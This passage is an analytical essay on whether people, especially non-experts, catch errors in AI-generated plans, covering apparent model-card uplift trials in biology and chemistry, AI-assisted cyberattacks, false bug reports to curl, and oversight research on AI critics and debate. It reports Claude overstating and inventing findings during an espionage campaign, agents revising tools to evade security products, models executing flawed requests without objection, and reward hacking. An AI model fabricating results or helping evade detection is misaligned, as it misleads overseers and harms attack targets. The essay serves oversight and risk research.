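A fairly small improvement in catching errors could matter a lot. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, people who averaged 4.3 failures would write a flawless protocol less than 1% of the time, compared with about 15% for people who averaged 1.8, the level at which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. These figures are rough, because real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols.

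### Most helpful where the user knows least

More than a dozen specialists also tested Mythos Preview in conversation and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

Several of these specialists independently told Anthropic that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that they might have this impression partly because errors are hard to recognize outside one's own field.

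Suppose a model gets one statement in ten wrong on every subject, and the gardener with the tomato trial asks it about pruning and about statistics. He catches most of its mistakes about pruning and none about statistics, and concludes that the model is better at statistics than at gardening. He may also have learned more about statistics, because he had more to learn. He would rate the model's statistics highly in either case, so we can't tell from his rating which explanation is right.

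The same warning applies to a later test in June, when chemists rated Mythos 5's help especially highly in a few areas. One was practical planning, where, according to Anthropic, the model covered "blind spots a scientific expert would miss". Bad advice about those blind spots would be the hardest for a chemist to notice.

In another April trial, ten PhD-level biologists spent up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview planning a large-scale biological attack. Outside experts graded the plans and found technical gaps in even the best ones. The specialists who tested the same model consistently arrived at largely feasible plans, but they rated their own work. The comparison suggests that whether flaws survive depends on the user's expertise, though part of the difference may come from who graded the plans.

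Some of the errors in the biologists' plans came from the biologists themselves. Graders noted cases in which a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model developed it without questioning it. If the gardener suggests putting the fertilized pots in the sun, the model may give him a detailed timetable for moving them there. Mistakes like this are particularly hard for a user to recognize because the idea was his and the model seems to agree with it.

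In *Foundation Models May Exhibit Staged Progression in Novel CBRN Threat Disclosure*, MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2025) describes a small experiment in which ten trained biologists used an older Claude model to reason about a biological risk that was not yet public and was new to them. The model's hallucinations misled them, and they did no better than two biologists who had only web search. When someone who already knew the topic guided the same model, it reasoned correctly. The biologists' training did not enable them to recognize which answers to reject or which questions to ask, though with groups of ten and two, this is closer to a case study than a measurement.

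### Generalists and specialists on the same task

In June, Anthropic reported an exercise that compared generalists and specialists directly. An outside group called Frontier Design ran the exercise, which gave six teams 16 hours to devise a new way to protect a crop against an imagined engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were microbiologists with more general training.

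Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce plans like these. The company concluded that Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge" and treated the exercise as its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be able to replace scarce experts.

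Six teams are too few to support such a strong conclusion. If the biologists' specialty made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. The result is some evidence against a large advantage for specialists, since they would rarely lose like this if they had one. But every team used the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. The teams also had to propose something new, which may have made knowledge of established methods less useful than usual.

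Each generalist also worked with a partner who knew how to get good work out of the model and who may have caught errors by asking it to justify or recheck its suggestions. The exercise therefore tested a biologist and an experienced AI user together, and a microbiologist without such a partner might have done worse.

The same system card also reports serious weaknesses in Mythos 5. People who tested the model on biology reported occasional outright errors that would be catastrophic if nobody checked them, and protocols that stayed superficial until an expert refined them. In a trial of attack planning, five teams of three (a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience, and a skilled user of language models) reported moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps when it was stress-tested.

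These findings are compatible with the generalists' success in the crop exercise, because the graders compared the teams with each other, and the best of the six plans could still have contained a critical flaw.

### Figures that look alike

An error can go unnoticed even by someone with the right training. In a separate trial, seven PhD chemists worked with Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that those with the model did significantly better, although three people make a very small comparison group. Chemists who tried the model reported that its calculated figures were presented with equal confidence whether they were taken from a source, estimated from known values, or made up. The chemists could tell which were which only by recalculating each figure independently.

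Suppose a model tells the gardener that his forty pots need 30 litres of water a day. The number might come from a growers' manual or from a guess between the figures for smaller and larger pots, or it might have no basis. An experienced tomato grower might be able to tell whether it is about right. Anyone else would have to calculate it from the size of the pots, the age of the plants and the temperature. As with Wei's 900-digit sums, checking the number would then take as much work as producing it.

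A user with no training can catch some wrong estimates by comparing a model's answers across separate sessions. Testers noticed that Mythos 5 gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantity in different sessions, and if two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. But the user still doesn't know the right number, and answers that agree may share the same mistake.

Users who spot an error can't count on the model to fix it. Testers of Mythos 5 found that it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. An outside team also observed that the model often detected scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway, without advising the user to reconsider. A generalist who makes such a request gets a flawed plan, even though the model had the information needed to reject it.

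Overall, Anthropic found that the model could do more for chemists with more expertise. This fits the idea that people with more knowledge catch more errors, but they may also ask better questions and so receive fewer errors.

### A slight edge for specialists

Frontier Design repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The order changed in the results Anthropic published in September, with the specialist teams scoring slightly higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

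Frontier Design interprets its results to mean that generalists using the model largely overcome their lack of expertise, while specialists keep a modest edge because they spot minor technical nuances and steer the model towards alternatives. For example, specialists noticed that several protective genes acted on connected processes, so using them together involved a trade-off. The model had not mentioned this, an omission like the missing random assignment in the tomato trial.

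The two exercises together involved five specialist teams and six generalist teams. The exercises used different models, so their results can't simply be combined, but in both, at least one generalist team did better than at least one specialist team. Differences between individual teams seem to matter at least as much as whether the biologists were specialists or generalists.

The testers had the impression that users who know how to challenge Mythos 5.1 catch its errors, while others carry them forward. The users who catch errors may know how language models tend to fail, or they may know the subject. The scientifically trained staff who tested the model for Anthropic presumably knew Claude well. They found that it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones, but they still needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers, so experience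 with the model apparently didn't replace knowledge of the subject.

The errors had also changed. In February, experts had complained of invented citations, and in June testers still found some, though they noted an improvement. By September the model almost never invented a citation, but it occasionally misrepresented what a real paper had found. A quick search exposes an invented paper, but someone who looks up a misrepresented one will find it and probably be reassured, unless they read it closely enough to see that its conclusion is different. The company says that catching this takes familiarity with the field. A generalist who is used to reading papers might sometimes manage it, but it would take much longer than a search.

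This shift fits Wei's "verifier's law", but the evidence for it consists of testers' impressions, because nobody published counts of either kind of error.

Some of the model's remaining faults were easier to see. Mythos 5.1 wrote plans that ignored limits its users had set, such as a small laboratory or staff. A user with only two assistants needs no special expertise to notice that a plan requires ten. The testers used a helpful-only version, which may have had more pronounced weaknesses than the released model, so their results may overstate how common the errors are.

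### The two later models

Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks, and according to Anthropic it didn't improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold for new kinds of weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested the model before release.

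Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The model did less well on open-ended scientific planning, where no computer can check each step.

Mowshowitz quotes the results of that planning exercise from the model's system card. Sixteen participants worked on a task about viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on one about rare-earth elements. A team with an expert on those viruses submitted the highest-rated report. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

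Most participants nevertheless said they could not have completed their task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 (13 of 16 in the virus task and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth task). They may well be right, because a plan that scores 3 out of 10 can still be better than anything they would have written alone. But how helpful they found the model is weak evidence of whether the plan would work.

The graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports, up from 8.4 days for the reports written with Opus 5.5. The average in the June crop exercise was 72.5 days, but the tasks were different, so the lower estimates here do not mean that the models became less useful.

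The model's most interesting errors were what the card calls "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mythos 5.2 cited literature that was only superficially relevant, treated small variations on existing work as more novel than they were, and misjudged which technical details mattered. The gardener's model might support its choice of fertilizer with a real study of tomatoes grown in open soil in a much hotter country. He could look up the study, confirm that the model had reported its result correctly, and still not realize that the result is very weak evidence about tomatoes in pots in his greenhouse. He would need to understand what makes results carry over from one setting to another, which is close to the expertise he wanted the model to supply.

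### Did people catch the flaws, or were there fewer to catch?

In the crop exercises, generalists did not do clearly worse than specialists. This seems to conflict with much of the other evidence, which suggests that catching a model's errors requires specialized knowledge.

One explanation is that the generalists caught errors about as well as the specialists. Another is that the model made fewer errors, which would shrink the gap between the two groups even if neither got better at checking. For example, if a specialist finds and repairs 75% of the critical flaws in a draft and a generalist 25%, a draft with fewer flaws would leave a smaller difference in the number each misses or fails to repair.

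| Model | Critical flaws in the draft | Left by the specialist | Left by the generalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Newer | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the older model, the generalist's plan contains two more critical flaws than the specialist's. With the newer model, the average difference is half a flaw, but the generalist still misses three out of four flaws.

This difference would look even smaller to the graders. If they noticed 30% of the flaws, roughly the share of major errors that the BMJ's reviewers found, they would find a gap of 0.15 flaws per plan in the newer model's plans, which is too small to detect in an exercise with two or three teams on each side. Good grades for generalists are therefore weak evidence that they recognize flaws.

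Other results from 2026 also suggest that trained scientists often miss these errors. In April, the biologists who used Mythos Preview left about as many critical failures as the model did alone. In September, testers saw some users carry errors forward, and the specialists' remaining advantage in the crop exercise came from noticing things. There is some evidence that the drafts also improved. Testers said Mythos 5 was more realistic and more critical of its own work than Mythos Preview, and invented citations became rare.

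But the newer models still made errors. Every attack plan from the June trial had at least one critical gap, and the November reports scored badly on feasibility. Most plausibly, better drafts raised the quality of everyone's plans, and the remaining flaws were too few or too subtle for the graders to separate the groups. The trials can't rule out that some generalist teams were also good at finding errors, especially since each included an experienced user of language models.

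An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving specialists and generalists the same harmless draft, with flaws the researchers know about, and recording which flaws each person finds. The comparison would then not depend on how good the model was. None of these trials did this, because they were designed to measure what a team could produce.

How generalists will do with future models depends on why they did well in the exercise. If they did well because the drafts were better, they will do better still with the next model without learning anything, and their failure to notice errors will protect the public less and less. If they did well because they checked carefully, a generalist who is in a hurry or has no experienced partner may do much worse than the teams in the exercise.

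### How few people the verdicts rest on

These assessments depend heavily on individual opinions. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help. Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third found it so weak that they scored it 0. A fourth expert could have made the split three to one in the model's favor or two to two. In April, Anthropic said it would treat top ratings from a third of its experts, and from at least three of them, as a sign that a model might be able to help create new kinds of weapons, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous.

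Anthropic relies on so few people partly because its automated tests have become too easy. In April, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. A score this high can't support a claim that the model is too weak, so Anthropic has to base that claim on weaknesses that only people can judge, such as poor strategy or a lack of original ideas. The company acknowledged at the time that its assessments increasingly depended on subjective judgments.

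More experts would make the verdicts more reliable, but their work is slow, and Mythos 5.2 was released only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, with Opus 5.5 in between. Independent assessment would also help. METR tested whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research and reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's, but Anthropic reported no comparable outside verdict on whether the model could replace scarce experts in biology. Frontier Design ran and interpreted the crop exercise, but that was only one part of the evidence behind Anthropic's judgment about biology.

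Larger panels would still be judging plans on paper. In June, Anthropic said a further limitation was that it could not test the model's biological designs in practice before release. If the biologist, the experienced AI user and the graders all missed a flaw in a crop plan, the plan would have received the same score as one that works.

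## When does trying a plan expose what reading missed?

Someone who carries out a plan gets evidence, called execution feedback, that the graders of the crop plans never had. A cook may not see from a recipe that the oven temperature is too high, but a burnt cake makes it obvious. Execution feedback can make up for a lack of expertise, which is a problem for any inability argument that relies on how badly people judge plans on paper.

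How much people learn from trying a plan depends on whether its flaw causes a visible failure, how soon that failure appears, whether they can trace it to its cause, and how many resources the attempt takes.

If the tomato plan sets the fertilizer dose ten times too high, the treated plants will probably look ill within days. The gardener loses some plants and a little fertilizer. The fertilizer is the obvious cause to suspect because the other row looks fine, though he might also blame the sun, since the treated pots are the sunny ones. If he picked a variety that grows poorly in pots, he sees the poor harvest only at the end of the summer, and pests, bad soil or missed watering could also have caused it.

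The lack of random assignment never causes a failure he can see. The sunny, fertilized pots produce more fruit, which is what he hoped for. If he repeats the trial next summer with the same layout, he will probably get the same result and become more confident in it. Swapping the two rows would expose the problem, but he would only think to do that if he already suspected that light made a difference.

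Plans to make something can have the same problem. Long projects include tests of progress, and a badly designed test can make a failed step look successful.

### How many attempts a flawed plan takes

Suppose a plan has four critical flaws. Each time someone tries it and fails, they find and remove one flaw with probability q. Otherwise they learn nothing and try again.

If q is 1, the first four attempts each remove a flaw and the fifth succeeds. If q is 0.5, removing each flaw takes two failures on average, so the plan fails an average of eight times before it works. In general, the average number of attempts is 4/q + 1.

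| Chance that a failure removes a flaw (q) | Average attempts | At ten minutes each | At three weeks each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 50 minutes | 15 weeks |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1.5 hours | 27 weeks |
| 0.1 | 41 | About 7 hours | About 2 years and 4 months |

Someone who is bad at learning from failure can still fix the plan in a working day if each attempt takes ten minutes. If each attempt takes three weeks, even someone who learns something from every failure needs more than three months.

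Skilled reading therefore saves more time when attempts are slow. If q is 0.5 and a careful reader removes two of the four flaws before starting, the average number of attempts falls from nine to five. That saves 40 minutes in the fast case and 12 weeks in the slow one.

The calculation assumes that the person makes one attempt at a time, can always tell failure from success, never gives up and never adds a new flaw. It also assumes that q stays constant and that a plan without flaws always works. The last assumption is unrealistic for laboratory work, where poor technique can make a sound plan fail. The person may then try to fix a step that was already right, as some of the novices in the cloning task may have done with their materials.

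People who can make many attempts at once may not need to fix a flawed plan. If a plan fails against 90% of targets and an attacker tries it on 30, it will work on three on average. If the targets are independent, the chance that it works on at least one is about 96%. The attacker can abandon the other targets without learning why the plan failed against them.

### Attackers who had to check the model's claims

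Computer security has unusually fast feedback, and there is some evidence of how real attackers use it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

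Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Login details it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anyone who tries a false password learns at once that it is false. But a trial doesn't expose a public document wrongly described as secret, because the document opens normally and its contents are as described. The operator has to know, or look up, that it was never secret.

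Anthropic doesn't report how many false claims the operators caught, or whether the model's errors explain why most of the intrusions failed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, one outside expert said it was believable that invented findings had needed correcting. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic suggested. If she is right, people may have done more of the checking than the company's estimate implies.

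Each attempt on a live target, unlike practice, may give the attacker away, so an attacker who needs 41 attempts is much easier to notice than one who needs five. In this case, the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation and ban the accounts.

In operations that Anthropic disrupted over the following year, software had taken over some of this checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its tools, and revised the tools until they went undetected. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. When software can read the result of an attempt, no person needs to recognize the flaw, and poor human judgment offers no protection. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts fail.

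### Running the code without reading it

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest, where trying a suggestion took little effort. Most said beforehand that they preferred to understand a model's code before running it. But the median time between the model suggesting a command and the participant reporting its output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reviewing them. This was true even of people with a lot of expertise.

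Running suggestions with little checking is reasonable in a contest, where a bad command wastes a few seconds and a correct flag confirms success. It would be reckless in a laboratory where each attempt takes weeks. Because the contestants barely tried to judge the suggestions, the 1% figure doesn't measure how well they could have done so.

Fast feedback was not enough for the weaker players. On hard challenges, novices gave the model too little information at the start, then kept pursuing an approach that could not work. Each failure was obvious, but the error messages didn't show that the whole approach was wrong, so q was close to zero.

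Some of the lowest-scoring teams repeatedly gave the model the full challenge, hoping for a better answer. This succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall. The commenter's suggestion to ask for a simpler program when the first one is hard to check is better, because it changes the request.

One participant with no experience in any of the contest's subjects did much better by asking the model to explain things and using the answers in the next request. This person solved several challenges and said their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask. Participants who knew little about security but had often used AI for it also tended to do fairly well, so part of the skill of learning from failure may carry over between subjects.

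Autonomous agents using the same models beat most of the human teams, and the best one would have come second. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agents writing their own prompts and choosing their own tools. An agent also sees the output of each command directly, while a novice reporting that output to a chatbot may leave out the line that matters.

Larger comparisons suggest that weaker users gained little from the models of 2025. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, with 157 participants. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and found no statistically significant uplift. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, with or without a model.

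*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a finding by the training company Hack The Box from a contest with 1,078 teams. Experienced teams gained from AI agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. The data come from the company itself, and the teams that used agents may have differed from the others in other ways.

This protection may already be out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with the people in RAND's earlier trial. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive cyber abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Novices may be no better at diagnosing failures than before, but agents can now do much of that for them.

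### When there is no flag to find

Unlike contests, most security work provides no confirmation of success. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses they find. The testers have to decide for themselves whether the evidence supports each reported weakness.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 people eight hours to test identical practice networks. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Those with the agent reported 15.3 valid findings on average, and those without it reported 5.6. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got findings from the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

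The same agent running alone produced 22 valid findings, more than the average participant with AI, but none from the internal network. It kept working on one application. When a participant's agent stalled on that same application, the participant told it to go back to another, which led further into the network. The agent ran alone only once, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that a partner can help by noticing that an approach isn't making progress, even without locating a specific error.

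Participants pointed out an error in only 40 of their 1,131 interventions. Execution sometimes exposed errors instead. One participant tried to reproduce a result the agent had reported, using a test the agent had written, and the attempt failed. The participant told the agent, which corrected the test and the report. Another participant noticed that an attempt was taking longer than experience suggested it should, which a novice could not have judged, and asked the agent to investigate. The agent then found and fixed the problem.

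Even so, experts rejected 25.5% of the findings submitted by people with AI. Some of the rejected findings described a success that nobody had demonstrated, and others credited a real result to the wrong machine. The 25.5% also includes findings rejected because they only repeated or extended another one, so it isn't a rate of false claims. Based on the published totals, the experts rejected about 19% of the findings from people without AI, so a large part of the problem is common to reports of this kind. The participants could have rerun more of their tests, but they were able to submit claims without doing so.

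A model can also be wrong about what is impossible. One participant's agent concluded that no promising options were left, and the participant stopped there. Another agent reached a similar conclusion, but its user told it to look more widely, and it then got into the internal network. We can't know whether the participant who stopped would have succeeded too. This kind of error may be the most persistent for an attacker, because an attacker who believes the model won't make the attempt that would reveal the error.

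### False bug reports to curl

The curl project shows what happens when people don't run an available test. Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that devices contain up to 30 billion copies of it. The project used to pay people up to $10,000 for reporting security flaws.

In May 2025 the curl project received a detailed report of a new way to attack its software, with a demonstration and debugger output. The function named in the report didn't exist and the debugging session was fake, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he wasted far too much time on it. His slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) add that the claimed crash doesn't happen, so the sender could have discovered that the report was false by running the demonstration.

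Many others sent similar reports. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw fell from one in six to one in 20 or 30. Sending an untested report took almost no effort and might have earned a reward. The project had to check each report, which could take several people anywhere from hours to days, according to Stenberg (2025) in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

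The project first asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting that they had. Banning senders didn't help much because they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked to some degree. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards, and it briefly moved to a different reporting system.

The reports then improved a great deal. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, 15 to 16% of them described confirmed security flaws, even though the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. In October he said that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Ending the rewards may have helped, but in early February he had seen signs that it might make little difference, and the AI tools were also improving.

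One improvement was that reports now often included a working reproducer, a small test that triggers the problem. Producing one used to be complicated, but now takes "just a prompt or two", according to Stenberg in *ignore the slop* (2026). A maintainer can run the test instead of judging the argument, much as a mathematician can check Euler's fifth powers with a calculator.

But a reproducer shows only that something happens, and the maintainers still have to decide whether it matters. In November, an Anthropic service that scans software for flaws sent curl 45 reports of suspected vulnerabilities with reproducers. The maintainers confirmed five, as Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no security significance, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. So few were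 confirmed partly because the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five were right about what kind of problem it was. The maintainers needed years of experience with curl to tell the difference. The project had already begun to handle minor reports in public so that anyone could help assess them.

The people who sent false reports to curl are an imperfect model of an attacker, because they could send dozens and hope that one succeeded, while someone who needs a plan to work has a strong reason to test it. Still, the case suggests that people may not use feedback even when it is easy to get. Some of the reporters may not have known how to run the test, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their AI agents produce.

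### Years of failure without a diagnosis

In biology, feedback is slower and harder to interpret. Novices in the Boston trial could repeat each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, and most still failed. If an attempt takes three weeks, eight weeks is only enough time for two full attempts.

A determined group might keep going much longer. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also ran the most extensive biological weapons program known outside a government. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) describes how the cult developed both kinds of weapons, drawing on interviews with key members. The biological program failed, but Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, so the barrier wasn't a lack of persistence.

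The cult's members kept trying, but that didn't get them a working program either. They never found out what was wrong, or they couldn't fix it. An attempt that has no effect reveals little about the cause, because it looks the same whichever step was at fault. If there are several flaws, someone who fixes only one will see the plan fail again and may conclude that the fix was a mistake.

Secrecy makes learning harder still, because members of a secret program can't take a failure to outside experts without risking exposure. In a strict hierarchy, people may also hesitate to tell their leaders that an attempt went badly, which leaves the group with a false record of what it has tried. These are general reasons to expect such groups to diagnose their failures poorly, and the cult is only one case.

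When Danzig presented the study, he contrasted the cult's biological and chemical programs. He said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a person with the right training can follow a recipe for chemical weapons (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Part of a hands-on feel is getting faster feedback by sensing early that something is going wrong. For example, an experienced baker can test whether yeast is alive by stirring it into warm water and waiting ten minutes, while a beginner finds out hours later from a flat loaf.

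Expertise thus affects what people learn from trying as well as from reading, because someone has to know which small test to run and what the result should look like. A model, which the cult didn't have, could supply some of this knowledge. In the table above, help that raises q from 0.1 to 0.5 would shorten a project with three-week attempts from more than two years to about six months. If the model also suggested small tests that split each attempt into shorter ones, the time would fall further. But the model can't make living things grow faster, and if its diagnosis is wrong, the user may need another three weeks to find out.

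## Can a second AI catch what the person misses?

Finding a flaw before anyone tries the plan is very useful when each attempt takes weeks. People who miss the flaw when they read the plan may still recognize it once an AI model points it out. Researchers have studied models that look for faults, called critics, mainly for *scalable oversight*, which means helping people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't check alone. The experiments use harmless material such as story summaries, short programs and doctors' notes.

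### Turning a search into a yes-or-no question

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike describes a useful bug report, which gives an input that makes the program fail and the line where things go wrong. A reviewer who would otherwise have to consider every line and every possible input can then follow the program through one case and decide whether the bug is real.

The person still has to know enough to decide whether the critic is right. If a critic tells the gardener that all his fertilized pots stand in the sun and that light alone could explain a bigger harvest, he can confirm this from experience. But if the critic objects that no step assigns the pots by chance, he has to understand why chance matters. The critic can explain, but then the gardener is again judging something in a subject he doesn't know. Criticism helps most when it leads to something the person can check without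 the missing expertise, such as a sum, a source or a test run.

Leike recognized that checking a report can be hard too. Demonstrating a bug in a large program may take a complicated test, and someone then has to check that test, perhaps with another AI assistant. He imagined a series of assistants, each helping people check harder work than the one before. He said that knowing when to trust them was a core open problem.

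A user can also challenge the model that wrote the plan, as Mythos 5.1's testers did, but must think to do so. A critic raises objections even if the user suspects nothing.

### Critics for summaries and code

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries of a text, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Other people then looked for faults, and some of them saw eight criticisms written by a model. People with the model's help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it.

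The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't. But people with help raised more objections, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Even with help, the original text and no time limit, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The critics also failed to name some flaws that the models could detect. A model's overall rating of whether a summary was flawed was a better guide for choosing between summaries than the specific flaws it named. Larger models didn't clearly close this gap. When a critic names no flaws, that is therefore weaker evidence that a text is sound than the model's ability to detect flaws might suggest.

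Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested AI critics on computer code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors to review the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize, both caught many more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers caught fewer mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, though some also lacked knowledge of the particular software.

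CriticGPT also reported problems in answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When contractors reviewed these answers again with the criticism, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without any criticism, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helps, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to, and a persuasive criticism can make a sound answer look bad.

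Reviewers working with CriticGPT wrote much more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They helped by removing false alarms, so the joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. Zhang and colleagues' novices, by contrast, often did worse than their models. The CriticGPT reviewers were programmers and could run the code, so they could check whether an objection was right.

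These models are now old, and AI-written bug reports have improved since. The working tests included with reports to curl in 2026 are close to what Leike described.

### When two models argue

When a critic is wrong, a second critic can object. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The models had the full story, but the human judges didn't.

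| What the judges had | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| The question and two possible answers | 60% |
| A single AI adviser arguing for one answer | 78% |
| Two AI debaters arguing for opposite answers | 88% |

The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so it was a worse guide than an ordinary model trying to be helpful. Still, the experiment suggests that hearing the other side helps people resist a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

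The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the debater on the wrong side could make up a different story. Two models arguing about the tomato trial could quote the plan, but no quotation from it can establish how much light reaches the shaded wall.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by having debaters argue about little-known developments in science and technology, with no shared text to quote from. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The study resembles *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested debate on claims about COVID-19.

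After reading a debate, people chose the correct statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. With only about 90 people in the debate group, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups could also easily be due to chance. The result is better evidence that debate can weaken a false belief than that it leads people to the truth.

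Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Expanding a panel of AI judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve its accuracy either.

Debate may also help before a model reaches its users. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models through debate made them less likely to game their scores, a problem that had worsened in earlier work. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which every oversight method tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the system being supervised became stronger.

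### False alarms and misplaced trust

A critic that objected to every step of a plan would flag every faulty step, but the person still wouldn't know which steps were faulty. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist.

Suppose a critic lists ten possible problems with a plan, of which two are real. A person with an independent 80% chance of judging each one correctly will confirm both real problems 64% of the time, but will also accept 1.6 false ones on average. They will judge all ten correctly only 11% of the time. Many false alarms are harmless, such as a suggestion to weigh the fruit twice, but acting on others can ruin a sound step.

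In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), people and AI models looked for design faults in screenshots of software. False alarms made up 0 to 14% of the human inspectors' reports, 17% of Gemini's and 18% of ChatGPT's. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. Respondents valued the reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained about nitpicking and misreadings, and some worried that the reviews could mislead decision-makers.

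People who know the subject may not mind false alarms much. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), university teaching assistants found that their AI tool marked students' work too strictly, but they preferred this to leniency because dismissing a false alarm was easier than spotting a problem the tool had missed. However, they also had a marking scheme to compare the work against.

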